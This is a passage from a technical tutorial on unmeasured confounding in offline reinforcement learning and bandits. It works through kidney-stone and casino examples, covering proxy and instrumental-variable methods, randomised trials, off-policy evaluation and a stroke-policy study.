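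This happens only because the doctors knew the true sizes. If they had chosen treatments using the scan reading alone, stone size would have affected treatment only through that reading, and adjusting for it would have been enough, even with its errors.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If the error rate is known, the analyst can work back to the true strata. With 20% errors, the expected number of patients with each reading is

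read as small = 0.8 × truly small + 0.2 × truly large

read as large = 0.2 × truly small + 0.8 × truly large

These are two equations with two unknowns. In matrix form, the readings are the true counts multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix of error rates, and the inverse of that matrix recovers the true counts. On average, the scan would class 122.2 of the surgery patients as small-stone cases and 227.8 as large, with 103.2 and 169.8 cures. So:

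surgery patients with small stones = (0.8 × 122.2 − 0.2 × 227.8) / 0.6 = 87

cures among them = (0.8 × 103.2 − 0.2 × 169.8) / 0.6 = 81

These are the original 81 out of 87. Repeating the calculation for the other cells recovers the whole table, and ordinary adjustment then puts surgery ahead by 5.4 points.

The 0.6 is the determinant of the matrix, which equals 1 − 2 × (error rate). It falls to zero when half the readings are wrong, and then the matrix has no inverse. The closer the determinant is to zero, the more dividing by it magnifies chance variation in the counts, so the correction needs data from many more patients when the scan is inaccurate.

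The error rate usually has to come from a sample of patients with accurately measured stones. If the analyst assumes 10% when the truth is 20%, surgery's estimated lead is only 0.2 points. Assuming 30% gives 53 cures among 43 operations on small stones, which is impossible, so the analyst would know something was wrong. The method also assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on the treatment or the result. It could depend on the result if a technician read the scans after learning how the operation had gone.

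### Two proxies and no error rate

*Proximal* methods use a second proxy instead of a known error rate. Suppose each patient had two scans, on different machines, with independent errors. Each machine misreads 20% of stones, but nobody knows that. The surgery patients' records would show:

| First scan | Cured | Second scan reads "small" |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 84.45% | 54.17% |
| Large | 74.54% | 24.58% |

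The analyst gives each reading of the second scan a score, chosen so that the average score equals the cure rate in both rows:

0.5417 × h(small) + 0.4583 × h(large) = 0.8445

0.2458 × h(small) + 0.7542 × h(large) = 0.7454

The solution is h(small) = 0.998 and h(large) = 0.663. The second scan reads "small" for 50.6% of *all* 700 patients, so averaging h over all of them gives 0.833, the correct cure rate for surgery. The same steps give 0.779 for puncture. The function h is called a *bridge function*. Its values aren't the cure rates of any real group and can exceed 1.

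With Z for the first proxy, W for the second and U for the missing confounder, the calculation is

P(y | do(a)) = P(y | Z, a) P(W | Z, a)⁻¹ P(W)

where P(y | Z, a) is a row of cure rates, P(W | Z, a) a matrix and P(W) a column. It works because both proxies depend on U. The inverse cancels the unknown error rates, leaving the adjustment formula with U as the strata. There are four conditions:

1. Adjusting for U would be enough if it were recorded: Y(a) ⫫ A | U, where Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under action a.
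2. Z is related to the outcome and to W only through U and the action: Z ⫫ (Y, W) | (U, A).
3. The action doesn't affect W, and nothing except U links them: W ⫫ A | U.
4. P(W | Z, a) is invertible for every action a, and U has no more distinct values than either proxy.

For continuous variables, the condition corresponding to invertibility is *completeness*. With X as the recorded context, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* requires that E[σ(U, A, X) | Z, A, X] = 0 only if the function σ is zero. In other words, the proxy Z must vary to some extent with any change in the confounder U.

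The analyst can check from the records whether P(W | Z, a) is invertible, but not whether the errors are independent. Suppose the "two scans" are copies of one reading. The matrix is then the identity, which is invertible, but the formula reduces to adjusting for a single misread scan, and puncture again leads by 1.7 points. If two doctors read the same blurred image, they would share some of their errors, and the estimate would fall between this one and the one from independent readings.

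### Tests of proxy methods

In a sequence of decisions, measurements from different times can serve as the two proxies. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses the previous and current states as proxies for a hidden variable that influenced both the doctor's actions and the rewards. It replaces the biased reward estimate with a chain of matrix products like the one above, then plans with a learned model.

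Venkatesh and Malikopoulos tested their method only in a simulation of intensive care. The simulation follows a patient for nine hours and records the patient's condition as one of four states, from stable to critical. At each step, the doctor chooses one of three treatment intensities, knowing whether the patient is high-risk, which the records omit. The learned policy achieved about 1.4% more reward than the policy of a learner that ignored the confounding. They estimated this difference from 1,000 simulated episodes and give no margin of error. Their model also predicted the mix of patient states more accurately from the second step on.

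The small gain is one reason for caution. Another is that the correction applies only to rewards, so the model of the next state still averages over the doctor's past choices and can still be confounded. The example also doesn't satisfy the paper's own invertibility condition, which requires inverting a matrix that relates full states to observations. Four recorded states and two risk levels make eight full states, but there are only four possible observations, so the matrix isn't square and has no inverse.

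Venkatesh and Malikopoulos point out that the method can't work if the hidden variable takes a new, independent value at every step, because earlier observations then contain no information about it. The bounds that Li and colleagues compute for sequences assume this independence, so they suit passing disturbances, whereas proxies suit lasting traits such as frailty.

The proxy experiments in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* are also simulations. Each involves a single decision: the dose of a drug, the price of a product or the bid for an advertisement. In the dosing task, a patient's hidden sensitivity U lies between 0 and 1, and the best dose is 1 − U. The simulated doctors acted on a biased estimate of U, while the learner received an unbiased but noisy proxy for it.

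| | With the proxy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, three tasks | 0.712 | 0.432 |
| Average error when evaluating policies | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Correlation of estimated with actual values | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The large gain in reward is weak evidence that the method removes confounding. The policy is a behaviour clone with the proxy as an extra input, so it can vary the dose according to each patient's approximate sensitivity. That would help even if there were no confounding. The evaluation results are more direct evidence about confounding, and their correlation of 0.17 is still poor. Simply conditioning on a noisy proxy also failed with the misread scan.

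### A hospital's habits as an instrument

An instrument helps because it affects the treatment but is unrelated to the missing variable. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a learner might conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also change prices, but they don't affect how much people want to fly, so price changes caused by fuel costs show the true effect of price on sales.

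The two hospitals in the bias-amplification example can play the same role. Each treats equal numbers of small and large stones, but Hospital 1 gives surgery to 80% of its patients and Hospital 2 to only 20%. Comparing patients *within* a hospital made the bias worse. Comparing the hospitals with *each other* removes it, if three conditions hold (Z is now the hospital):

1. Relevance: the hospital changes the chance of surgery, so P(surgery | Z) differs between the two.
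2. Independence: the hospitals' patients are alike in whatever is missing, Z ⫫ U.
3. Exclusion: the hospital affects recovery only through the treatment it chooses, Y ⫫ Z | (A, U).

Hospital 1 cures 81.8% of its patients and Hospital 2 cures 78.6%. Under these conditions, the difference can come only from the extra surgery, so

effect of surgery = (81.8% − 78.6%) / (80% − 20%) = 3.2 / 0.6 ≈ 5.3 points

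This is the correct average effect for an equal mix of small and large stones, and the calculation does not use stone size. However, the estimate is imprecise: with 350 patients in each hospital, its standard error is about 5 points.

Dividing by the difference in surgery rates also magnifies the bias from any violation of the conditions. If better nursing at Hospital 1 raised its cure rate by 2 points whatever the treatment, the estimate would be 3.3 points too high. If the hospitals' surgery rates differed by only 6 points instead of 60, the same nursing would add 33 points. Independence matters just as much. If local doctors sent difficult cases to the hospital known for surgery, so that 60% of the stones there were large compared with 40% at the other, the estimate would fall to −0.2 points, hiding surgery's advantage.

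### Whose effect an instrument measures

Comparing the hospitals gives no information about the treatment effect for patients who would get the same treatment at either one. If no patient would have surgery only at the hospital that uses it less, the formula gives the average effect among patients whose treatment depends on the hospital. Statisticians call these patients *compliers* and the average effect among them the *local average treatment effect*. In the example above, 60% of small-stone patients and 60% of large-stone patients are compliers, so the average effect among compliers equals the average effect among all patients.

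A policy may apply to people very different from the compliers. Suppose the small-stone cure rates in the table are swapped, so that puncture is better for small stones and surgery for large ones. Suppose also that both hospitals treat every small stone by puncture and differ only in how often they operate on large stones. The instrument then correctly shows that surgery is 4.3 points better for compliers, all of whom have large stones. But if an agent that can't see stone size gave everyone surgery on this evidence, its cure rate would be 1.1 points lower than if it gave everyone puncture.

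One can avoid this gap by assuming that the hidden variable doesn't change the size of the effect. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* makes this assumption by writing the reward as a function of the recorded variables and the action, plus an error term that contains the confounder's influence. In the original kidney-stone table, surgery's advantage is somewhat larger for small stones than for large ones, so the assumption would be slightly wrong there and badly wrong in the swapped variant.

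The paper combines two confounded data sets to learn a policy for a third setting. The method uses instruments to estimate the reward function from the first data set, which has the right relation between actions and rewards but the wrong distribution of a side variable that affects the rewards. It then averages that function over the side variable as it occurs in the second data set, which has the right distribution of that variable but the wrong rewards. The paper tests the method only in simulations, one with a single decision (six contexts and five actions) and one with a sequence of five decisions. The figures below are for the largest samples or the levels at which the errors stopped falling.

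| Method | Error in estimated rewards, single decision | Reward lost compared with the best policy, five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| No instruments | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| Only the data set with the right rewards | 0.24 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Both data sets pooled, no adjustment | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Only the full method kept improving as the data grew. But with 250 records from each source, its error was about 1.7, several times the level at which the cruder methods' errors eventually stopped falling. It also chose worse policies when the instruments had less influence on the actions. The simulated data satisfied the instrument conditions by design, so the results show that the calculation works when those conditions hold, but not how often real data meet them.

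The experiments don't test a second version of the method, which adds a proxy step for cases where the action affects the side variable. Its stated conditions make both proxies independent of the confounder given the context. This independence is right for an instrument, but it is hard to see how the second proxy could correct for a confounder it is independent of.

### Inferring the variable from patterns

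An analyst can try to reconstruct the missing variable with a *latent-variable model*. The model assumes that every patient belongs to one of a few hidden groups, and that the groups explain why certain variables in the records are correlated. After fitting the model, the analyst adjusts for the inferred group.

If each stone is either small or large and is scanned twice, there are five unknowns: the share of small stones, and each scan's error rate for small and for large stones. The readings supply only three independent proportions, so many different answers fit them. A third scan brings the count to seven unknowns and seven proportions, which is usually enough to find the error rates, provided the scans' errors are independent of one another among small stones and among large stones. With a fourth scan there are nine unknowns and 15 proportions, and the extra proportions can help to check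 that assumption.

Other models use patterns across actions. If doctors order more monitoring, stronger painkillers and surgery for sicker patients, the combination of orders is evidence of how sick a patient was. But this method can detect only what influenced several of the actions. If stone size affected only the choice between surgery and puncture, the other orders would give no information about it. The model might instead find groups that reflect which doctor was on duty. Doctors' habits are closer to an instrument than to a confounder, so adjusting for them could amplify the bias.

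These methods therefore replace the assumption that nothing is missing with assumptions about how many hidden groups there are and how they affect the records. The four kidney-stone counts fit both a model with two hidden groups, as in Hospital A, and a model with none, as in Hospital B, but the two models lead to opposite treatment choices. A good fit is not evidence that the inferred variable is the confounder. The approach is more convincing when the hidden variable persists over time and affects many separate observations.

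*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* tested this favourable case in four simulated games. In each game, a hidden variable kept one of two values for the whole episode, and each step gave a noisy hint about it. A neural network inferred the value from the episode so far. Agents that used this inference succeeded 98.7% of the time on average, compared with 74.7% for standard agents and 98.6% for agents that received the true value.

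These agents learned by acting, not from a confounded log, and the network was trained on the true values of the hidden variable. Someone therefore has to record the variable during training, so this setting is closer to runtime confounding than to one where the variable is never measured. The rewards probably also helped the network a great deal. In one game, each episode has 12 hints that are each right about 65% of the time. A majority vote of the hints would identify the hidden value in only about 85% of episodes, but the network identified it in 100%.

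### Choosing a method and noticing when it fails

It is usually best to check first whether anyone can still measure the missing variable for some of the patients. Measuring a few hundred stones properly would show the scan's error rate and whether it depends on the treatment. If nobody can measure the variable, the next option is two proxies with unrelated sources of error, such as a scan and the patient's pain on arrival. An instrument is a better choice when the decision-makers can explain why similar patients got different treatments, and when those differences affected the kinds of patient the new policy will treat. Latent-variable models need the most repeated measurements and are the hardest to check. If none of these is available, the records can support only the bounds.

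Each method has failures that show in the data and failures that don't:

| Method | Signs of failure | Failure without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy, known error rate | More cures than patients, or negative counts | A slightly wrong error rate |
| Two proxies | A nearly non-invertible matrix; estimates that jump when a few records change | Errors that the proxies share |
| Instrument | Little difference in treatment; groups that differ in age or other recorded traits | A direct effect on the outcome |
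| Latent variable | Answers that change with the number of groups or the starting point of the fit | Groups that reflect something other than the confounder |

Some extra checks take little effort. If neither of two proxies affects the outcome or depends on the treatment, swapping their roles should give about the same answer. Two instruments should also give similar estimates, unless they affect different kinds of patient. One can also hide a confounder that *is* in the records, such as age, apply the method without it, and compare the result with ordinary adjustment that includes age. A match shows that the method can work on data of this kind and size, though the proxies for age may be better than the proxies for the variable that is missing from the records.

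## Running an experiment to settle the choice

The methods so far all need an assumption about the missing variable that the records can't confirm. A hospital that tosses a coin to choose treatments for new patients doesn't need such an assumption, or even need to know that a variable is missing.

### Why a coin toss works

A coin toss has nothing to do with the size of a stone, so both treatments get the same mix of stones, apart from chance. In symbols, P(z | a) = P(z), and the pooled cure rate becomes

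P(y | a) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z | a) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z) = P(y | do(a))

The same holds if z is the surgeon's experience, the patient's frailty or something nobody has thought of. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), point out that the statistician Ronald Fisher wanted random assignment because experimenters can't list every factor that might matter. In their example, doctors prescribe an expensive drug mostly to wealthy patients. Unknown to the doctors, these patients are better nourished and would recover anyway, so the drug looks more effective in the records than it is. A trial that assigns the drug at random avoids this bias even if nobody asks about income or diet.

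The groups will still differ slightly by chance. With 850 patients per treatment, the share of small stones would typically differ by about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 52 in the hospitals' records. Puncture's cure rate is 17.9 points higher for small stones than for large ones, so the smaller imbalance reduces the case-mix term from 9.4 points to about 0.4. The trial's margin of error accounts for this chance imbalance.

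If some patients refuse the treatment they were assigned by coin toss, comparing patients by the treatment they received can bring the confounding back. Comparing them by assigned treatment avoids this, and the coin toss can then serve as an instrumental variable.

### How many patients it takes

The usual formula for the number of patients per treatment is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

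where p₁ and p₂ are the two cure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With the adjusted rates before rounding (83.25% and 77.89%),

n = 7.85 × 0.3116 / 0.00288 ≈ 850

The trial therefore needs about 1,700 patients (850 per treatment), more than twice as many as the records contain. For 90% power, it needs about 1,140 per treatment. If the staff also measured each stone and compared patients with stones of the same size, this would reduce the 850 to 800, a reduction of only about 6%, even though stone size was essential for interpreting the records.

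At the prices in the original study, treating half of these patients with surgery would cost about £1.4 million more than treating all of them with puncture. The puncture group would also have about 46 fewer cures than the surgery group, which is a reason to stop using the worse treatment as soon as the evidence allows.

### Starting from confounded estimates

An agent can run the experiment itself, learning from each patient before it treats the next. This is a bandit problem, like the earlier slot machine with five arms. The agent's regret is now the total reward it loses over all rounds by not always taking the best action.

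An agent that inherited a preference for puncture can unlearn it, because its own choices don't depend on the stones. Each new result pulls its estimates towards the true 83.3% and 77.9%. The time this takes depends on how much weight it gives the old records and how often it tries surgery. Suppose it simply adds its new patients to the 700 old ones, and cures occur at exactly the average rates:

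| How the agent chooses | New patients before surgery takes the lead |
|---|---|
| Coin toss for everyone | about 600 |
| Coin toss for 10% of patients, current leader for the rest | about 1,400 |
| Current leader for everyone | about 14,200 |

The last agent never tries surgery, so it can switch only when its estimate for puncture falls below surgery's *recorded* rate of 78.0%. Puncture's true rate is barely lower than that. A run of failures would usually make the agent switch sooner, but half the time the switch would still take more than about 2,600 patients. If puncture's true rate were 78.1%, the agent might never switch.

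In their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues simulated this problem with 5,000 confounded records of two actions. The true success rates were 40% for the better action and 30% for the other, but the rates in the records were 0% and 37.5%. The agent used the *upper confidence bound* method (UCB), which picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate. That estimate is the action's average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the agent gathers more data on it. The records made the agent favour the worse action, and the bias in its estimates didn't fully disappear until the end of the 10,000 rounds. An agent that started with no records soon found the better action.

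Once an agent has its own results, it can compare them with the recorded rates. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the records are confounded or conditions have changed, and the agent should stop pooling the two sources.

### Letting the old data narrow the search

An agent that ignores the records altogether loses the bounds they place on each action's value, which hold without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues keep each action's optimistic estimate within these bounds, so the estimate never exceeds the highest value consistent with the records.

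In a second version of the simulation, the true success rates were 40% for the better action and 10% for the worse one. From the records alone, the better action's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, and the worse one's from 10% to 30%. Because these ranges overlap, the records can't rule out the worse action. But the agent tried the better action first, because its upper limit was higher, and its optimistic estimate for that action then moved towards 40%. Since the worse action's rate couldn't exceed 30%, the agent had no reason to switch, and it settled on the better action almost immediately.

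The theorem behind this compares r, the upper limit for the worse action, with μ, the true average reward of the better one. If the worse action falls short by Δ, then after T rounds

regret ≤ 8 log(T)/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ, if r ≥ μ

regret ≤ (1 + π²/3)Δ, if r < μ

The first line is the ordinary guarantee for UCB, which grows with time, while the second is constant. In the example just given, with T = 10,000, the guaranteed limit falls from about 247 to 1.3. In the earlier version, with success rates of 40% and 30%, the worse action's upper limit was 50%, so the bounds didn't help and the agent performed about as well as one without records.

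The kidney-stone records wouldn't help in this way, because their upper limit for puncture is 91.3%, well above the 83.3% that surgery achieves. Such bounds are most useful against an action that people used often and that often failed. If doctors had given a treatment to 90% of patients and cured half of those patients, it couldn't cure more than 55% of all patients.

The method assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. If they don't, an upper limit can be too low. Because the limit overrides the agent's own results, the agent may then never find out that an action has improved.

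Wang and colleagues get a stronger result for sequences of decisions, but they assume the records can be adjusted for confounding. The records must contain either enough of the confounders or an intermediate step through which the action has its whole effect. The second option, *front-door adjustment*, also requires that the confounder doesn't affect that step directly. The agent then adds the adjusted records to its own experience. Wang and colleagues prove that this multiplies the regret guarantee by a factor that falls towards zero as the adjusted records become more informative. By their account, an earlier method based on bounds needs weaker assumptions, but its regret eventually matches that of an agent without records.

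### The greedy casino

Random assignment gives the right average for each action, but a better policy may be hidden inside those averages. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl show this with an imaginary casino. It has two slot machines, and it knows that players choose between them according to whether they are drunk and whether a machine's lights are blinking. The players don't realise this. The casino's machines detect drunkenness and set the chance of winning accordingly:

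| Player | Lights | Player's own choice | Machine 1 pays out | Machine 2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

All four situations are equally common. Players who choose machine 1 for themselves win (10% + 20%)/2 = 15% of the time, and so do those who choose machine 2. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, and inspectors test for this by assigning players to machines at random. Under random assignment, machine 1 pays out (10% + 50% + 40% + 20%)/4 = 30% of the time, and so does machine 2. The casino therefore passes the inspection, even though customers who choose their own machine win at half the legal minimum rate.

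Neither the records nor the trial gives any reason to prefer one machine. But suppose players notice which machine they are about to choose and then play the other one:

inclined to machine 1, plays machine 2: (50% + 40%)/2 = 45%

inclined to machine 2, plays machine 1: (50% + 40%)/2 = 45%

This rule wins three times as often as following the inclination. It also picks the better machine in all four rows, so a player who knew about the drunkenness and the lights could not do better. The inclination depends on both hidden variables, and here it provides all the information about them needed to choose the better machine.

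Bareinboim and colleagues compared three agents over 1,000 rounds, averaging the results of 1,000 runs. Rawat later ran the same comparison independently with 500 runs. All three agents used Thompson sampling to explore.

| Agent | Regret, original | Regret, Rawat |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.47 | 150.00 |
| Learns separately for each inclination | 11.03 | 11.04 |
| Also starts from the records and favours the current leader | 0.94 | 1.21 |

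The first agent loses 15 percentage points per round, the difference between 45% and 30%, and more practice doesn't help. The last agent can use the records safely because they show exactly what happens when players follow their inclination, so it only has to learn what happens when they go against it. Rawat also tested the last agent's two additions separately. Starting from the records reduced the regret to 1.68, and favouring the current leader reduced it to 6.23, so most of the improvement came from the records.

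With only two actions, the records and an ordinary trial together are enough to calculate the missing rates. The trial's average for action a mixes people who were inclined to a with people who weren't, so subtracting the first group gives the second:

P(win | do(a), inclined otherwise) = [P(win | do(a)) − P(a) P(win | a)] / [1 − P(a)]

For either machine, this rate is (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15)/0.5 = 0.45. When Rawat started an agent with these rates, its regret was only 0.19.

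A second game from the 2015 paper is closer to a reversal. Players who choose machine 1 win 40% of the time, and those who choose machine 2 win 15%. When machines are assigned at random, machine 2 wins slightly more often than machine 1, 37.5% of the time against 35%. The best rule is again to go against the player's inclination, which wins 45% of the time. An agent that relied on the records would pick the worse machine. Using the trial results instead would correct that choice, but the agent would still miss the best rule.

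### Recording what the doctor would have done

A hospital can use the same idea by asking the doctor, before the coin toss, which treatment they would choose. The staff record the answer, toss the coin, and later compare the treatments separately for each intended choice. Here are the cure rates such a trial would find for the kidney stones, with the original rates and with the small-stone rates swapped between treatments, as in earlier examples:

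| Cure rates | Doctor's intended choice | Surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Surgery | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Original | Puncture | 88.5% | 82.6% |
| Swapped | Surgery | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| Swapped | Puncture | 83.5% | 87.5% |

With the original rates, surgery is better whatever the doctor intended, so recording the intention doesn't change the policy. With the swapped rates, an ordinary trial would correctly find that puncture is better on average. But a hospital that then gave everyone puncture would cure 81.2% of its patients, while its doctors were already curing 82.0%. Recording their intentions would show that the hospital should follow its doctors' choices, even without any record of stone size.

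Detecting such differences takes many more patients. Among patients the doctors would send to surgery, the swapped rates differ by only 1.6 points, so a trial would need about 11,400 of these patients per treatment. With two treatments, the hospital can avoid much of that effort by combining an ordinary trial with its old records, provided the doctors still choose treatments as they used to.

In their 2026 introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that uses the intended action is never worse than the best one that ignores it. If there is no unrecorded confounder, the two are equally good, because the intended action adds nothing useful to the data. It also adds nothing when it comes from software that computed it from the recorded variables alone. The intended action helps only if it comes from a person or program with access to information that the agent lacks.

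People also change their minds while they think, so Bareinboim and colleagues count only the final intention, just before the person acts. A doctor who knows that a coin will decide may examine the patient less carefully, in which case the stated intention contains less information than a real decision would. The resulting policy also needs a doctor to state an intention for every future patient.

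### When experimenting is too slow or too dangerous

An experiment has to give some people an action that may be worse. Wang and colleagues note that trial and error is often unsafe and even unethical in medicine and driving. A coin toss between two accepted treatments is easier to defend when doctors don't know which one is better. They can't tell from the kidney-stone records if stone size is missing.

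A trial must be much larger to detect a difference in a rare outcome. By the formula above, detecting that a treatment halves the rate of a complication from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 patients per treatment. Detecting a drop from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000. A trial big enough to compare cure rates may therefore be too small to show whether the treatments differ in their most serious harms.

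Long sequences of decisions cause a similar problem. Ten choices between two treatments allow 1,024 sequences, so a trial with 1,700 patients would average fewer than two patients per sequence. *Sequential multiple assignment randomised trials* handle this by randomising again at each decision and sharing data between sequences that begin in the same way. After a fixed number of patients, the experimenter adopts the policy with the best estimated result. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that choosing a good number in advance is hard, and that losses accumulate steadily until the random phase ends. Learning a simulated task can take far longer. Wang and colleagues cite more than 100 million steps of practice for an agent to play Atari games at a human level, which is possible only because mistakes in the simulation harm nobody.

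### How a changing split can bring the reversal back

Websites often introduce a new version gradually, so that a faulty one reaches few customers. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, which draws on experiments at Microsoft, warns that a gradual rollout makes it easy to pick the wrong version because of Simpson's paradox.

Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors a day. On Friday it shows a new page to a random 1% of them, and on Saturday to a random 50%. People buy more on Fridays, whichever page they see:

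| | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 2,970/99,000 (3.0%) | 33/1,000 (3.3%) |
| Saturday | 750/50,000 (1.5%) | 850/50,000 (1.7%) |
| Both days | 3,720/149,000 (2.5%) | 883/51,000 (1.7%) |

The new page did better on both days but looks much worse overall. Assignment was random on each day, but the probability of being assigned the new page changed between days, so the day became a confounder. Two thirds of the old page's visitors came on Friday, compared with 2% of the new page's. (These counts are invented, and one can treat the rates as exact.)

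Keeping the split constant prevents this. If it has already changed, the shop can compare the pages within each day and weight the days equally, which gives 2.25% for the old page and 2.5% for the new one. It can also weight each visitor by the inverse of the probability of seeing the page they saw. For the new page, that is 100 on Friday and 2 on Saturday:

(33 × 100 + 850 × 2) / 200,000 = 2.5%

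Bandit agents can also run into Simpson's paradox, because they constantly change their action probabilities. An agent that keeps a single running average for each action pools data from periods when those probabilities differed. If success rates also drift, an action can look better than it is because the agent chose it more often when success rates were high.

Large weights can produce erratic estimates in adaptive experiments. Rawat describes a remedy that combines doubly robust scores with a second set of weights, roughly proportional to the square root of each action's probability at the time. This makes the margin of error more reliable, but it weights the periods differently for different actions, so it suits success rates that stay constant. For the shop, weighting the days by these square roots gives about 2.4% for the old page and 1.9% for the new one, which brings back the reversal.

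Another design that Rawat describes, *exploration sampling*, is meant to find the best policy to use after the experiment. Researchers used it to compare six ways of recruiting people for an agricultural advice service in India, with about 10,000 participants in 17 waves. Each option's share of the next wave is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current probability that it is the best. With two options, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so each always gets half the participants. With six, the shares change from wave to wave, so the analyst has to adjust for the wave, just as the shop has to adjust for the day.

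## Testing a claimed improvement over past decisions

Trying a learned policy on real cases is slow and can be risky, so developers usually test it on old records first. *Off-policy evaluation* uses logged data to estimate how well a policy other than the behaviour policy would do. If the records omit a confounder, the evaluation can repeat the mistake the policy learned in training.

A developer using the kidney-stone records without stone size would report that treating everyone with puncture cures 2.3 percentage points more patients than the doctors did, when it would actually cure 2.4 points fewer. Setting aside some patients for testing wouldn't reveal the error, because the same doctors chose those patients' treatments in the same way.

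### Two ways to score a policy

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) trains a model to predict the total future reward of each action, on the assumption that the policy under test, π, makes all the later decisions:

Q(s, a) = reward + γ × Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

FQE averages the values of the actions that π would take in the next state s′, whereas Q-learning uses the highest value available there. For a single decision, FQE simply averages predicted outcomes. It requires a state that contains every confounder and a model flexible enough to fit the true values.

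*Importance sampling* applies inverse-propensity weighting to a whole policy. It gives a recorded sequence more weight if π is more likely than the behaviour policy to take the actions in it. The propensities must account for every confounder, and overlap must hold for every action π would take.

Neither method avoids the causal assumptions. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, point out that off-policy evaluation needs assumptions equivalent to those of causal inference, and nobody can verify either set. Agreement between the two methods isn't evidence against confounding. On the four kidney-stone counts, they agree exactly, both giving 82.6% for puncture.

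### When the old recommender is the confounder

Users of a recommender system can click only on the items it showed them, and it showed each item mainly to people it predicted would like that item. When developers test a new recommender on those clicks, the old recommender acts as a confounder. In *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, Jeunen and London (2023) credit Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021) with describing how this confounding can produce Simpson's paradox.

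Jeunen and London's own example has a niche item that some users love and a popular item that everyone likes fairly well. Suppose 40% of users are fans of the niche item, and the old system showed each user the better item for them 90% of the time. The success rates are then:

| | Fans (40% of users) | Other users (60%) | If everyone saw it | In the old system's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche item | 100% | 0% | 40% | 86% |
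| Popular item | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The niche item looks better in the records because 36 of every 42 people who saw it were fans. Showing it to everyone would cut the success rate from 70% to 40%. This isn't a full Simpson's paradox, because the niche item is better for its fans. Jeunen and London simulated two million records and found that importance sampling with estimated propensities kept choosing the wrong item until the old system's choices were close to random. With the numbers above, the ranking becomes correct only when the old system shows users the item that is worse for them more than about 22% of the time.

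A common check on importance weights is whether they average 1. Jeunen and London prove that propensities estimated by counting actions pass this check whether or not a confounder is missing. In the kidney-stone records, the 350 puncture patients each get a weight of 2 and the 350 surgery patients a weight of 0, so the average is 1, but the ranking is still wrong.

Jadidinejad and colleagues proposed correcting for this by weighting with estimated propensities. Jeunen and London object that an item's propensity is often estimated as if it were the same for every user, which leaves the confounding in place. Weighting would work if the old system had recorded the true probability of each choice.

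### A stroke policy whose gain disappeared

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, traces an apparent gain to how the reward was defined. The data come from a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke admissions at 20 hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. A policy chose among six options, mostly combinations of blood-thinning drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and again at discharge.

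The reward depended mainly on the modified Rankin Scale, a measure of disability that runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), three months after the stroke. Rhee tried 14 reward designs and five families of algorithm, though not every combination. In a first comparison with the same reward for all five families, none showed an improvement over the doctors. Rhee then took one version of conservative Q-learning through the main reward designs and scored the resulting policies with FQE:

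| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Three-month outcome minus predicted outcome | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Same, with the original penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Same, with predicted deterioration also subtracted from the penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
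| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| One-year outcome minus predicted outcome | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

The first result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and would not be significant after correcting for the 14 rewards tested. The second has a much lower p-value (p = 0.0002), but the gain was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.291) after Rhee removed each patient's predicted outcome and predicted risk of deterioration. The gains were small even before that adjustment. One point on the Rankin scale is worth 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point.

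### How severity enters through the reward

A patient with a mild stroke will probably have a good outcome whatever the treatment, so a reward based on the raw outcome largely measures how ill the patient was at the start. If doctors also choose treatments by severity, an evaluation can credit a treatment for good outcomes that were likely without it. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*. To test for it, Rhee trained a model to predict the outcome from 743 features known before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the reward.

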